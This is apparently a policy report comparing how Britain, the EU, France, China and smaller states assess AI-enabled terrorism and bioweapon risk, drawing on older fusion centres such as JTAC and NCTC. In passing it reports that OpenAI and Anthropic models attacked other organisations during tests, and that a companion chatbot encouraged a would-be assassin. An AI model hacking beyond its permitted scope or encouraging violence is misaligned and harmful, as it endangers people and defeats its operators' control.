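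McCallum used firmer language a year later, in his speech of 13 October 2026, saying that MI5 had "caught terrorists seeking to exploit AI" to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack. Of the misuses he discussed, he gave most weight to AI's potential to change the stakes on biological weapons, a potential he described as "not yet realised". He worried that failed safeguards could help people with little skill and that AI could generate new pathogens, according to LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail*.

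McCallum and the heads of Britain's two other main intelligence agencies also briefed the Cabinet that month. He told ministers that AI was the most important thing they should be thinking about, according to Okaz's *الاستخبارات البريطانية*, which relays a report in *The Times*. The paper described the briefing as part of a roughly annual review rather than a response to an imminent danger.

These speeches are good evidence that terrorists use AI, because MI5 can see what its suspects do. They are weaker evidence about biological weapons, because there McCallum was forecasting. He gave no figures, named no models and did not say whether AI had made any of the suspects more capable. Agency heads also have a reason to stress new threats when they need money. However, McCallum said he was "not easy to alarm", according to Rediff's *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (2026),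 which quotes him more fully.

Some experts disagree with this emphasis. *MI5 opens an AI threat centre* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Filippa Lentzos of King's College London considers well-resourced groups and states the more immediate concern, because AI "amplifies expertise that is already there". The disagreement affects which agency should lead. Unskilled plotters inside Britain are MI5's responsibility, but MI5 would depend heavily on foreign intelligence to learn about a weapons laboratory abroad.

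### MI5's AI Threat Assessment Centre

In the same speech, McCallum announced the AI Threat Assessment Centre (AITAC), a fusion centre inside MI5. It draws on experts from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the National Cyber Security Centre and the National Crime Agency, which investigates serious organised crime. MI5 had launched the centre earlier in 2026, according to CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons*. McCallum wants its assessments, which use both secret and open sources, to "separate the bluster from the realities".

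AITAC comes closer than any other body in these countries to being designed for the whole task, which requires both AISI's knowledge of what models can do and MI5's knowledge of the suspects. McCallum also said that MI5, GCHQ and MI6, the foreign intelligence agency, were working closely with AISI. His statement was more direct than the government's usual public mention of a "national security community".

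UA.News' *MI5 establishes AI threat assessment center in the UK* reports that the centre will rank AI threats, but ministers will decide how to respond. This keeps the assessors out of policy, unlike Jay Clayton's two jobs in Washington.

None of AITAC's three named partners is a weapons laboratory or a public health agency, even though biological weapons are McCallum's greatest concern. AISI employs some specialists in the field, and AITAC may well consult the defence laboratory, Dstl, without saying so. If it does not, it will struggle to judge which steps of an attack a plotter would still fail at, even with AI.

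MI5 has run two similar centres before, the terrorism centre and the newer Joint State Threats Assessment Team, which dates from June 2017. Officers from many departments staff the state threats team, and a board of senior officials from the intelligence agencies and policy departments oversees it, according to MI5's *Joint State Threats Assessment Team*. MI5's director general is ultimately responsible for the team. AITAC could copy this structure, which gives other departments some say over an assessment that MI5 hosts.

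### Suspects who consulted chatbots

Public cases show that investigators usually read a suspect's conversations with AI only after an attack. On 1 January 2025 a serving American soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, shooting himself just before the explosion. Seven people had minor injuries. Six days later the police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives and related subjects. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given information already public on the internet and had warned against harmful activity.

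In May 2025 a bomber attacked a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four people. The FBI examined his records and found that he had used an AI chat application to research explosives. The public learned of this in June, when prosecutors charged an alleged accomplice.

In a British case, a chatbot gave encouragement rather than technical help. On Christmas Day 2021 police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail in the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, which he said he had brought to kill the Queen. In 2023 a judge sentenced him to nine years. Between joining the app Replika on 2 December and his arrest, he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a companion chatbot. When he told it that he was an assassin, it replied approvingly. The company's computers held strong evidence of his intent before he reached the castle, but the authorities saw it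 only afterwards.

No one has shown that any of these attacks depended on AI. The soldier had military training, the Palm Springs bomber could have searched the web instead, and Chail already had violent fantasies. None of the attackers attempted catastrophic misuse. The cases provide little evidence about uplift, but they show that people sometimes tell a chatbot things they hide from everyone else.

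### How a company's warning reaches the police

A warning has to pass through several steps. Software flags a conversation, and an employee decides whether it breaks the company's rules. Somebody then decides whether it is serious enough to report. The company has to work out where the user lives and which police force to contact, perhaps in another country. An officer who may never have seen a chatbot transcript then has to compare the conversation with what the police already know.

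In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI banned the future killer's account but decided not to contact the police. After the shooting, it found that the killer had kept using ChatGPT through a second account.

The Canadian police had been to the killer's home several times over mental health concerns, and had once seized guns there and later returned them. OpenAI's reviewers did not know this when they judged how dangerous the user was, and the police had not seen the conversations. Officers might still have done nothing with a report, but they were better placed than a reviewer in another country to judge whether the violent messages were fantasy.

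The law would probably have allowed OpenAI to alert the authorities. Canada's federal privacy law lets a company disclose information to them on its own initiative if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the information relates to a crime, or merely suspects that it relates to national security. American law on stored communications has a narrower exception for emergencies that involve a danger of death or serious injury, and OpenAI's original test resembled it. Neither exception requires a company to report anything. In Britain, it is a crime to withhold information that one knows or believes could help prevent a terrorist attack, but this would be hard to enforce against a reviewer in California.

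Companies also need to know whom to call. Wasil and colleagues imagine AI company employees worried about a national security threat who do not know which official would take them seriously. They propose that the government run a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise AI emergencies, and that officials regularly interview developers' staff. A hotline might have helped the OpenAI employees who wanted to alert the police, although their employer's rules could still have stopped them from sharing a user's messages.

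The FBI's role in screening DNA orders is a useful precedent. Since 2010, US government guidance has asked companies that make DNA to order to screen their customers and the sequences they request. A company that cannot resolve its doubts about an order should contact the weapons coordinator at the nearest FBI field office. The coordinator understands the subject, and the company does not have to show that an attack is imminent. AI developers could report suspicious biological questions the same way, with a lower threshold for reporting than for ordinary violence.

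A lower threshold would produce more false alarms. OpenAI reported more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, or about two a day. Police forces could probably handle ten times as many, especially if the cases were spread over several countries. They could not investigate every student who asks how a toxin works, and if they tried, the few reports that mattered would get lost among the rest.

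### The case for a security-service lead

Unlike testing institutes, MI5 and the FBI already stop attacks. Between the start of 2020 and October 2025, MI5 and the police disrupted 19 late-stage plots and intervened in hundreds of other developing threats, according to techUK's *MI5 Director General issues latest threat update*. Such work can also produce unexpected warnings. LBC's *'In this new world, we should expect to be tested'* (2026) reports that MI5 Director General Ken McCallum described an investigation into a 13-year-old right-wing extremist in Britain that helped another country prevent a lethal attack.

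A security service can also investigate its own suspicions. If AITAC's analysts suspected that an extremist group had found a way round a model's safeguards, MI5 could ask an informant in the group or seek a warrant to read its messages. AISI could only test whether the method worked. MI5's findings would also help reduce uncertainty about the number of people with intent, one of the least certain inputs in Righetti's estimate.

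Security services can borrow experts in advanced AI and biology, which partly answers the usual objection that they employ few of their own. MI5 (2022) made public a partnership with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, and AITAC draws on AISI's experts. But borrowed expertise does not guarantee sound conclusions. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001, the FBI enlisted outside laboratories to trace the spores. It spent years investigating the wrong scientist, who later received a government settlement, before concluding in 2008 that an army biodefence researcher had sent the letters. In 2011 a National Research Council panel found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from.

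Critics complain that security services watch known groups and miss unknown individuals. The army researcher in the anthrax case belonged to no terrorist group and worked legally with the pathogen. In Britain, Axel Rudakubana murdered three girls in Southport in July 2024, and police later found that he had made ricin at home. Teachers had referred him three times to Prevent, the government's programme for steering people away from terrorism, but officials closed the case each time. A later review found that they had given too much weight to his lack of a clear ideology.

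MI5 has partly adapted. By 2025 its terrorism investigators were focusing mainly on individuals and small groups, techUK reports. But it still has to find them, and its staff have other work. Its caseload of threats from foreign states has quadrupled in ten years, Constantin reports. MI5 could easily give a lone person with a chatbot and no criminal record lower priority than a Russian sabotage plot.

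Giving these agencies more access to chatbot records would also put lawful users under surveillance, because biologists, novelists and worried parents ask about the same subjects as terrorists. Lawful users have reason for concern, since a court opinion unsealed in May 2023 described more than 278,000 improper FBI searches of a foreign intelligence database, including searches about American protesters. Software can't reliably pick out the dangerous users either. RUSI, a British defence think tank, concluded that systems for predicting an individual's behaviour are likely to be of limited value for threat assessment, though software can usefully flag material for a human to review.

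Much of this surveillance is unnecessary for an assessment. Analysts can estimate how many people are seeking help with toxins, and whether safeguards stop them, from totals and anonymised examples. They need a name only when there is a reason to investigate someone. A government could therefore let developers send anonymised patterns to the assessment centre, and send names to the police only above a published threshold. An independent body could check both.

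Secrecy is the hardest objection to answer, because the ministers and judges who oversee MI5 rely largely on what it tells them. In July 2025 the High Court in London dealt with a case in which MI5 had given false evidence to three courts about an informant who had attacked his girlfriend, and found MI5's inquiries into the matter deficient. The falsehood came to light because a BBC journalist had kept records of his conversations with the agency.

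McCallum's promise that AITAC would give government "a single version of the truth" adds to this concern. He reasonably wants to spare ministers the confusion of competing departmental views. But before the Iraq war, the experts who dissented on the aluminium tubes were right, and a single agreed version might have left out their view. AITAC should record which partner disagrees with a judgement and why.

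MI5 is a good host for the joint assessment because it holds the evidence on intent that other bodies find hardest to get. AISI should stay outside MI5 and continue to run the tests and publish the results. Parliament and outside scientists would then have some chance of noticing if an AITAC assessment contradicted AISI's findings on what a model could do.

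## The European Union, China and smaller states

The European Union can compel AI companies to let officials test their models, which Britain's institute cannot do. But it has no equivalent of MI5. The EU's treaties leave national security to the 27 member states, whose security services decide what to share with Brussels. INTCEN, the EU's small intelligence centre, writes its assessments mainly from reports that member states choose to send. Europol, the EU police agency, helps national forces exchange information but cannot arrest anyone.

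The AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), holds the power to test models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) compared the rules of 20 jurisdictions that host no leading AI developer. It found that only the EU legally obliges developers to evaluate their models, and that almost none of the evaluation bodies studied had the power to act on their findings.

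### What the EU AI Office can demand

The EU AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that may cause large-scale harm. It presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the US Senate bill of 2025. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents and cyber attacks among the risks developers must address. The duties therefore cover biological weapons, which the NSA's benchmark leaves out. They also apply to open-weight models, which the White House excluded from its testing programme.

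The Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can send a developer a binding request for information with a deadline, and an incomplete or misleading answer can lead to a fine. It can evaluate the model itself if the answers are not enough, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. It can then order the developer to reduce a risk. In extreme cases it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

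WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €30 billion could face a fine of €900 million. A recall would achieve much less against an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

Before August the Commission had to ask companies for access, and it got less than Britain did. Its officials met Anthropic four or five times about Mythos without reaching an agreement, while the British institute had already tested the model. Britain had no law to rely on, but the companies already knew its testers. OpenAI offered the Commission access to a cyber model without being pressed. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that the Commission had not yet decided which of its bodies would receive that access.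 Anthropic later offered Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

### The first formal requests

The Office sent its first formal requests on 29 August, 27 days after it gained the power to do so. According to Mondaq, it sent two sets. One covered the safety and security of models, independent testing, and how developers monitor a model after its release. The other went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and training data. News reports often give only the 30-company figure, which makes the safety inquiry look broader than it was.

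The Commission did not publicly name the companies that received the safety questions, but cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* identifies them as OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had admitted that their models attacked other organisations during tests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the risks were currently concentrated in cybersecurity, but warned that powerful models might later fall into the hands of terrorists or help people develop biological weapons.

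The questions about monitoring could be useful for a threat assessment, but companies may answer them by describing only how they monitor users, without reporting what those users have done. To learn how many users had sought help with toxins, the Office would probably have to ask specifically.

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their hacking incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. This is mildly encouraging, because companies might hide problems from an office that can fine them. But the Office could not yet fine anyone, and both companies were about to make the incidents public anyway.

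### Staff and contracts

In late July the Office had 145 staff, including 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the safety team at 36, while Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that it had more than 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). By any of these counts, the team is less than half the size of the British institute's technical staff.

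The Commission has proposed another 38 posts. *EU to Crack Down on AI Deepfakes, Illicit Imagery and Hacking* (2026), an Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast, describes this expansion as already under way, but Soares reports that it still depended on the EU's 2027 budget. The Office can also consult a panel of 60 independent scientists, who can prompt an evaluation by alerting it to a dangerous model.

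The Office hires contractors for much of the specialist work. It put out a tender worth €9.08 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Of this, €1.8 million is for CBRN risks and €2 million is for cyber attacks, according to a forum post, *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*. The tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, requires contractors to work out with the Office how an attack might happen and which results should cause concern. They must also build new tests that only the Commission can see, and run red-teaming exercises and uplift studies on request.

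FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, won the CBRN contract with several partners. The contract lasts three years, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). If it is worth the full €1.8 million, it provides €600,000 a year, which could pay for a few specialists and written tests but probably not for regular laboratory trials.

The partners include SecureBio, which helped analyse the transcripts from Hong's laboratory trial, and GovAI, which published Righetti's risk estimate. SecureBio had already built biological tests for the American testing centre (SecureBio, 2026). Hiring the same experts saves time and makes results easier to compare across countries. But if these experts misjudge which step of an attack is hardest, the American and EU assessments may both repeat the mistake.

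None of the partners is an intelligence agency or a state weapons laboratory. The Office can obtain good evidence about models and may compel developers to describe what they see, but it depends on member states for evidence about suspects. A French or Polish security service that learned of a plot to use AI would have no general duty to tell the Office. In *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the European Commission promises to bring member states, industry and EU bodies together, which may improve the exchange of information about hackers. The document does not address biological weapons.

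Political pressure could also limit what the Office does. Soares reports that when the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". Schwab and colleagues cite the analyst Anton Leicht, who considers enforcement against leading AI developers politically fragile. The Google case gives some reason to doubt him, since the company changed its search results in September, according to etailment. But a fine over search results is easier to defend in a trade dispute than a ban on a leading AI model, and the Office has not yet had to attempt such a ban.

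The Office would be most useful in a threat assessment if a member state's analysts could ask it to test a specific concern. For example, a national security service might learn that a group was using a certain model to plan an attack on a power network. The service could send the Office a description of the method without naming the group, and the Office could test whether the model helped. etailment reported that in mid-September the Commission was still building its secure environment for such tests.

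### France coordinates existing bodies

France announced a national institute for AI evaluation and security, INESIA, on 31 January 2025 without creating a new agency. It connects four existing bodies: the national cybersecurity agency (ANSSI), the computer science institute Inria, the national measurement and testing laboratory, and a government team that analyses digital platforms. The prime minister's General Secretariat for Defence and National Security steers it together with the economy ministry.

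The secretariat is a sensible place for work on AI misuse. It prepares meetings of the president's defence council, oversees ANSSI and coordinates national plans for a CBRN attack. Its officials routinely handle classified information and have contacts in the intelligence services. A new institute inside a science ministry would need years to build such contacts.

This arrangement also has weaknesses. Each of the four bodies has its own director, budget and priorities, so the secretariat must persuade them to spend time on a test. None of them specialises in biology or nuclear weapons. France has strong experts in both fields at the defence ministry's CBRN laboratory and the atomic energy commission, but neither organisation is a member, and nor are the domestic and foreign intelligence services. The secretariat may well consult all of these organisations privately, but the publicly known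 arrangement covers only model testing and leaves the rest of a threat assessment to informal contacts.

### China's institutes and ministries

China's counterpart to these institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is also a coalition. It links existing organisations such as Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and a research academy under the industry ministry. The association presented itself at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. It has mainly represented Chinese researchers in discussions abroad and is not a regulator.

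The ministries and the Cyberspace Administration of China, which polices the internet, handle regulation. Companies that offer chatbots to the public must assess the chatbots' security and register them with the Cyberspace Administration. These checks focus on forbidden content, much of it political. The industry ministry handles technical standards and the sector's growth. The Ministry of State Security gathers intelligence abroad and counters spying at home, work that Britain divides between MI6 and MI5. The Ministry of Public Security runs the police.

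Chinese authorities recognise catastrophic misuse as a danger. In September 2024 China's cybersecurity standards committee published a governance framework warning that AI could make it easier for non-experts to design and obtain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published tests of how far various models could contribute to cyber attacks and to biological and chemical dangers. The state certainly also has agencies that know who might attempt such misuse.

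Chinese officials have said little about whether state security officers advise the AI testers, who combines the results into one judgement, or who would warn the country's leaders. This work may still be happening in secret, since the Ministry of State Security publishes even less about its methods than MI5 does. Access to unreleased models is probably less of an obstacle than in the UK, because the Chinese government can order companies to hand them over. Independence is harder to achieve, because the Shanghai laboratory and the Beijing academy also develop AI models.

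Foreign governments learn about Chinese models mainly by downloading and testing them, as the American centre does. The EU can also demand documents from a Chinese company that offers a model in Europe. Broadband Breakfast names DeepSeek among the companies the AI Office will monitor.

### Canada, Australia and Kenya

Most governments have neither a market as large as the EU's nor China's control over developers. Canada announced its AI safety institute in November 2024, with C$50 million over five years, and split the work between two organisations. CIFAR, a research organisation that already ran a national AI programme, funds academic-led projects. The National Research Council, the government's own research body, works on problems that officials choose.

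Each half of the institute can partly make up for the other's weaknesses. Academics publish their methods and may notice a danger that no minister has asked about, but they seldom have security clearances and may prefer an interesting problem to a dull but urgent test. The council can take on the urgent test and work with cleared officials. Neither half investigates people, so OpenAI's records on the Tumbler Ridge killer would have been outside the institute's work even if the company had reported them.

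Australia announced its institute in November 2025 and put it in the industry department. The government promised A$29.9 million, less than half of what the British institute receives in one year. The Australian institute tests models and advises regulators, who keep their existing powers. It started late enough to learn from other institutes, and in May 2026 it agreed with Britain to exchange findings.

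Kenya has an AI safety institute with a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but no publicly documented computing resources of its own. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting obligations for AI providers that Schwab and colleagues count among the most demanding in the 20 jurisdictions they studied.

### Who did what in three joint tests

All three countries belong to an international network of AI institutes, whose ten members include the EU but not China. The network published three joint testing exercises in 2024 and 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers from Oxford, the University of the Witwatersrand and the Centre for AI Security and Access, examines who did the work and whether taking part enables an institute to carry out tests on its own.

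The exercises grew more ambitious. In the November 2024 pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran three standard tests on Llama 3.1, an open-weight model. In February 2025, Singapore led a test of two open-weight models in ten languages with more than 6,000 translated prompts, and Britain led a separate part on cybersecurity. The July 2025 exercise tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on data leaks and fraud, and Britain again led on cybersecurity.

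Adan and colleagues made one record for each institute in each exercise, for a total of 29 because the United States did not join the third. From the published reports, they noted whether each institute had led, designed something new, or only translated and analysed, and whether it ran the models itself or worked on results from another institute. An institute counted as a lead if it led any part, as "executing" if it did not lead but ran models, and as "contributing" if it had some other role. The table covers only the two later exercises because the pilot report gives no role for the seven institutes other than its three leads.

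| Institute | Documented role in February 2025 | Documented role in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore and the United Kingdom | Led and ran models | Led and ran models |
| Japan | Led and ran models | Translated and analysed |
| Australia | Ran models | Ran models |
| France | Contributed a cyber test | Designed new tasks and ran models |
| Korea | Translated and analysed | Ran models |
| EU AI Office | Helped with analysis | Ran models |
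| Kenya | Checked and analysed answers | Designed new tasks, translated and analysed |
| Canada | Translated and analysed | Translated and analysed |
| United States | Helped with analysis | Did not take part |

In every exercise, the institutes that led also ran the models, while participation varied among the other members. Australia ran its own tests in both of the later exercises, months before its government announced an institute, so a country can begin with researchers it already employs. France contributed a cyber test in February but has no documented model runs in that exercise. By July, less than six months after its government announced INESIA, France was running its own variations, which suggests that a coalition of existing bodies such as INESIA can become useful quickly.

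Kenya's role also grew. In February its staff checked answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis for that language. In July they created ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. France's was the only other non-lead institute to contribute new tasks. But Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and scored them with its own tools, and no model runs by Kenya appear in the reports. Adan and colleagues conclude that Kenya gained influence over what the exercise tested but not the means to repeat it.

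Money alone does not explain this, because Canada is rich and has no documented model runs either. Canada translated and analysed material in Cantonese and Farsi. Adan and colleagues accept that Canada, and possibly Kenya, may have chosen to specialise. They also warn that the reports may describe the leads' work more fully than everyone else's, so a missing record does not prove that an institute ran no models.

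The study has limited relevance to catastrophic misuse, because none of its three exercises tested for help with biological or chemical weapons and only the cybersecurity parts were closely related to it. But the scoring problems it describes would affect any test. In July 2025 the automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the scoring model. For most kinds of risk, they did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A government that relied on such scores might wrongly believe that a model refuses dangerous requests in its national language.

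### What a small state can do

A state with a small budget can build its own tests, rely on allies, or use the law to make companies provide information, but few such states could afford to do all three well.

A government that builds its own tests understands the results and can repeat them. A small team can start with open-weight models, which it can test without the developer's permission. But it may spend its whole budget on tests that soon become too easy for new models, as Britain's Zero Energy range did for GPT-6.2 Astra. A small state would do better to test what others neglect, such as whether a model's safeguards work in the state's own languages. Adan and colleagues cite research showing that models produce more harmful content in languages with little training data. An attacker anywhere could exploit that weakness with a translation tool.

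Relying on allies is much cheaper, and for nuclear questions it may be the only choice. But the ally decides what to share and when. Even Britain reportedly lost access to new American models for a time in September 2026. A smaller country might not learn that there were concerns about a model. It may also receive a conclusion without the evidence, as American officials did with Curveball's claims before the Iraq war. Joint tests reduce this risk if the visiting staff run some of the models themselves, because they can then recognise a weak result. Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant lead at least one part and have direct access to the models.

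Legal power works best for a government that controls access to a large market. The EU can threaten to exclude a company from 27 countries, but a developer might stop selling to a small state that demanded too much. The state might also face pressure from the US government. Even a company that complies could send thousands of pages that nobody in the ministry can assess, and officials might then assume the model is safe because the paperwork is complete.

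A small state may gain something from the EU's rules without passing its own, but Schwab and colleagues report that researchers disagree about how much. Some expect developers to give European customers full documents and everyone else the minimum, because they can do this without changing the model. Others reply that the EU's code of practice requires safety measures in the model itself, which would protect users everywhere. If they are right, a country like Kenya would benefit from safeguards built for Europe, but it would still not see the evidence that those safeguards work. It could pass a modest law asking developers for a summary of what they had already told the EU. Complying would cost a company little, so the company would have less reason to leave the market.

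Most small states would probably do best to rely on allies for the expensive tests of weapons and cyber capabilities, and to keep a few people who can run models and question the results. The rest of their effort should go into evidence that no ally can easily supply. Britain may be able to tell Kenya how well a model explains how to produce a toxin, but Kenya's own security service is much more likely to know whether anyone in the country is trying to make it.

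## Earlier threat-assessment bodies and how long they took to work

MI5's AI Threat Assessment Centre and the American Super Intelligence Force both date from 2026, so neither has a record long enough to judge, but three older bodies do. Britain's Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre (JTAC) and the US National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC) are counterterrorism fusion centres. The US Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office (CWMD) merged existing units in the Department of Homeland Security and also runs detection programmes.

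| | JTAC | NCTC | CWMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| What prompted it | Bali bombings, October 2002 | Attacks of September 2001 | Reviews of overlapping programmes, from 2013 |
| Opened | June 2003 | May 2003, as a forerunner | December 2017 |
| Founding statute | None | December 2004 | December 2018 |
| First useful output | New threat levels, June 2003 | Daily threat reports, 2003 | Programmes inherited from older offices |
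| First serious failure | London bombings, July 2005 | Airliner bomber, December 2009 | Very low morale, by 2019 |

### Britain's Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre

The bombs in Bali killed 202 people, including more than 20 Britons. MI5, which then assessed such threats, had underestimated the danger in Indonesia. In December 2002, the Intelligence and Security Committee, the parliamentary body that oversees the agencies, asked for a threat level system that government departments would find more useful (Intelligence and Security Committee, 2006). The Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre (JTAC) launched on 2 June 2003, less than eight months after the attack, according to the date a minister gave MPs (Hansard, 2003). Two days later, the government introduced a new seven-level threat scale.

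The Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre (JTAC) could open quickly because it needed no act of Parliament and little recruitment. MI5, MI6, GCHQ, Defence Intelligence, the police and the transport ministry's security division lent it specialists who already had clearances, an arrangement known as secondment. JTAC still staffed itself this way in August 2022, according to a job notice, Devex's *Regional Threats Analyst* (2022). It has grown to include 16 departments and agencies. According to MI5's *Introduction to Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre (JTAC)*, its head answers to MI5's director general, and the Cabinet Office chairs a board that checks whether JTAC gives departments the analysis they need.

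The government does not publish JTAC's budget. According to a later report by the Intelligence and Security Committee, the prime minister announced a 10% increase in JTAC's resources in March 2008, and about 20 Defence Intelligence staff worked there that year.

In November 2003, five months after JTAC opened, the national threat level rose to "severe general" because of credible intelligence about a planned attack. The authorities disrupted the plot and arrested the people involved. MI5 and the police probably deserve most of the credit, since JTAC's analysts do not run investigations. But by the summer of 2004, ministers and senior officials were praising JTAC's reports for putting scattered intelligence in context. The committee called JTAC a success and suggested a similar body to deal with the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

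On 26 May 2005 JTAC lowered the national threat level by one main step, to "substantial", after investigators had followed up and discounted the leads that had kept it high. JTAC judged in its summary that no group had both the intent and the capability to attack Britain. By its own definitions, that might have justified an even lower level, but the analysts were still worried by how much extremist activity they saw, and they warned that an attack "might well be mounted without warning". Six weeks after JTAC lowered the level, four suicide bombers killed 52 people on London's transport network.

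The committee found the decision "not unreasonable" and thought it unlikely to have affected the chances of preventing the bombings. Transport officials worked from a separate threat level for their sector, which had not changed, and nobody had told the transport companies about the national level. The committee therefore questioned the value of a system whose levels could change with little or no practical effect.

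It also criticised how JTAC reported what it did not know. A review of the intelligence on Iraq had recommended in July 2004 that assessments state their limits clearly, but JTAC's reports had no standard section for these limits until September 2005. JTAC's May 2005 report on railways said on the front page that there was no suggestion of a current tangible threat, but did not explicitly warn that terrorists could be planning an attack undetected. An assessment that no one is trying to use AI to make a biological weapon would need the same warning, because a person working alone with a chatbot may leave no trace that an agency can detect.

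### The US National Counterterrorism Center

The United States opened the Terrorist Threat Integration Center, the forerunner of the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC), almost 20 months after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It answered to the director of central intelligence, who then ran both the CIA and the wider intelligence community. Its analysts came on loan from the CIA, the FBI and other agencies, and in 2003 they began producing a daily threat report for the president.

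The new centre had its first public embarrassment within a year. In April 2004 the State Department published the centre's figures on terrorism in 2003, and officials cited them as evidence that America was winning the fight against it. The figures left out attacks from the last weeks of the year. A corrected version in June raised the number of deaths from 307 to 625.

The 9/11 Commission recommended a stronger centre in July 2004. President Bush created the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC) by executive order the following month, and Congress put it into law in December. The law made it the main body for analysing and integrating intelligence on terrorism, except purely domestic terrorism. Bush's order told agency heads to give its director prompt access to their terrorism information unless the law forbade it. The NCTC's budget is secret, but it says it has a workforce of more than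 1,000 people, including contractors, from about 20 departments and agencies.

On 25 December 2009 Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a Nigerian trained by al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen, tried to blow up an airliner with nearly 300 people on board as it approached Detroit. His bomb failed to explode properly, and passengers and crew overpowered him. The month before, his father had told American embassy officials in Nigeria that he feared his son had fallen under the influence of extremists in Yemen. The National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC) entered the son's name in its database of known and suspected terrorists, but nobody put him on the no-fly list. Other agencies had collected reports that al-Qaeda in Yemen was working with a Nigerian.

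The Senate intelligence committee published its findings in May 2010 and listed 14 points of failure across several agencies. It concluded that the NCTC was not organised adequately to fulfil its missions. Congress had told the centre to integrate all this intelligence, but no agency saw itself as responsible for tracking and identifying every terrorist threat. Analysts also lacked software that could search all the government's databases together. The NCTC responded by setting up a "pursuit group", whose analysts were assigned specifically to follow up small clues that might otherwise be neglected.

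### The US Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office

The Department of Homeland Security created its Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office (CWMD) in December 2017 by merging its nuclear detection office with most of its health office and some smaller units. No attack prompted the merger, but members of Congress had worried for years that the department spread its work on these weapons across too many offices. Congress confirmed the arrangement a year later in a law due to expire after five years.

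CWMD has typically had a little over $400 million a year and fewer than 300 federal employees. Much of the money buys and supports detection equipment, so the office's budget is a poor guide to the cost of an analysis centre. CWMD also had working programmes from its first day because it took over existing ones, such as BioWatch, a network of air samplers used to check for biological attacks in large cities.

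In 2016, before the merger, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the department had not fully documented the costs, benefits and limitations of combining the offices. In 2018 it reported that the department's work on chemical weapons was still fragmented and asked CWMD to write a strategy. The merger had also put nuclear detection specialists and public health doctors, who had little in common, in the same office. In a 2019 ranking of more than 400 federal offices by staff satisfaction, CWMD came near the bottom. A 2021 GAO report on morale also ranked it among the lowest in the department. That year the GAO warned that the technology meant to replace BioWatch was immature and could produce false alarms.

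The Department of Homeland Security's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office (CWMD) could do useful work when it had a clear question and a deadline. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 asked the department to evaluate how AI might help people develop or produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. CWMD led the study and delivered it about six months later. The Trump administration still proposed in its 2025 budget to break up the office and move its functions to other parts of the department.

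### Staff, data and responsibility

Both terrorism centres opened quickly largely because they used seconded analysts, who already knew the subject, held clearances and had colleagues they could call at their home agencies. But each secondment leaves the home agency short of an analyst, and the centre loses that analyst's experience when the secondment ends. In JTAC's second year, the parliamentary committee was already asking for proper career planning so that agencies would keep sending experienced people.

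Borrowing staff works less well for AI because few government employees know how to test advanced models. If the British institute lent ten people to MI5's new centre, it would lose almost a tenth of its technical staff. A new AI body could therefore borrow intelligence analysts, as JTAC did, but would have to hire some technical specialists directly and wait for their clearances.

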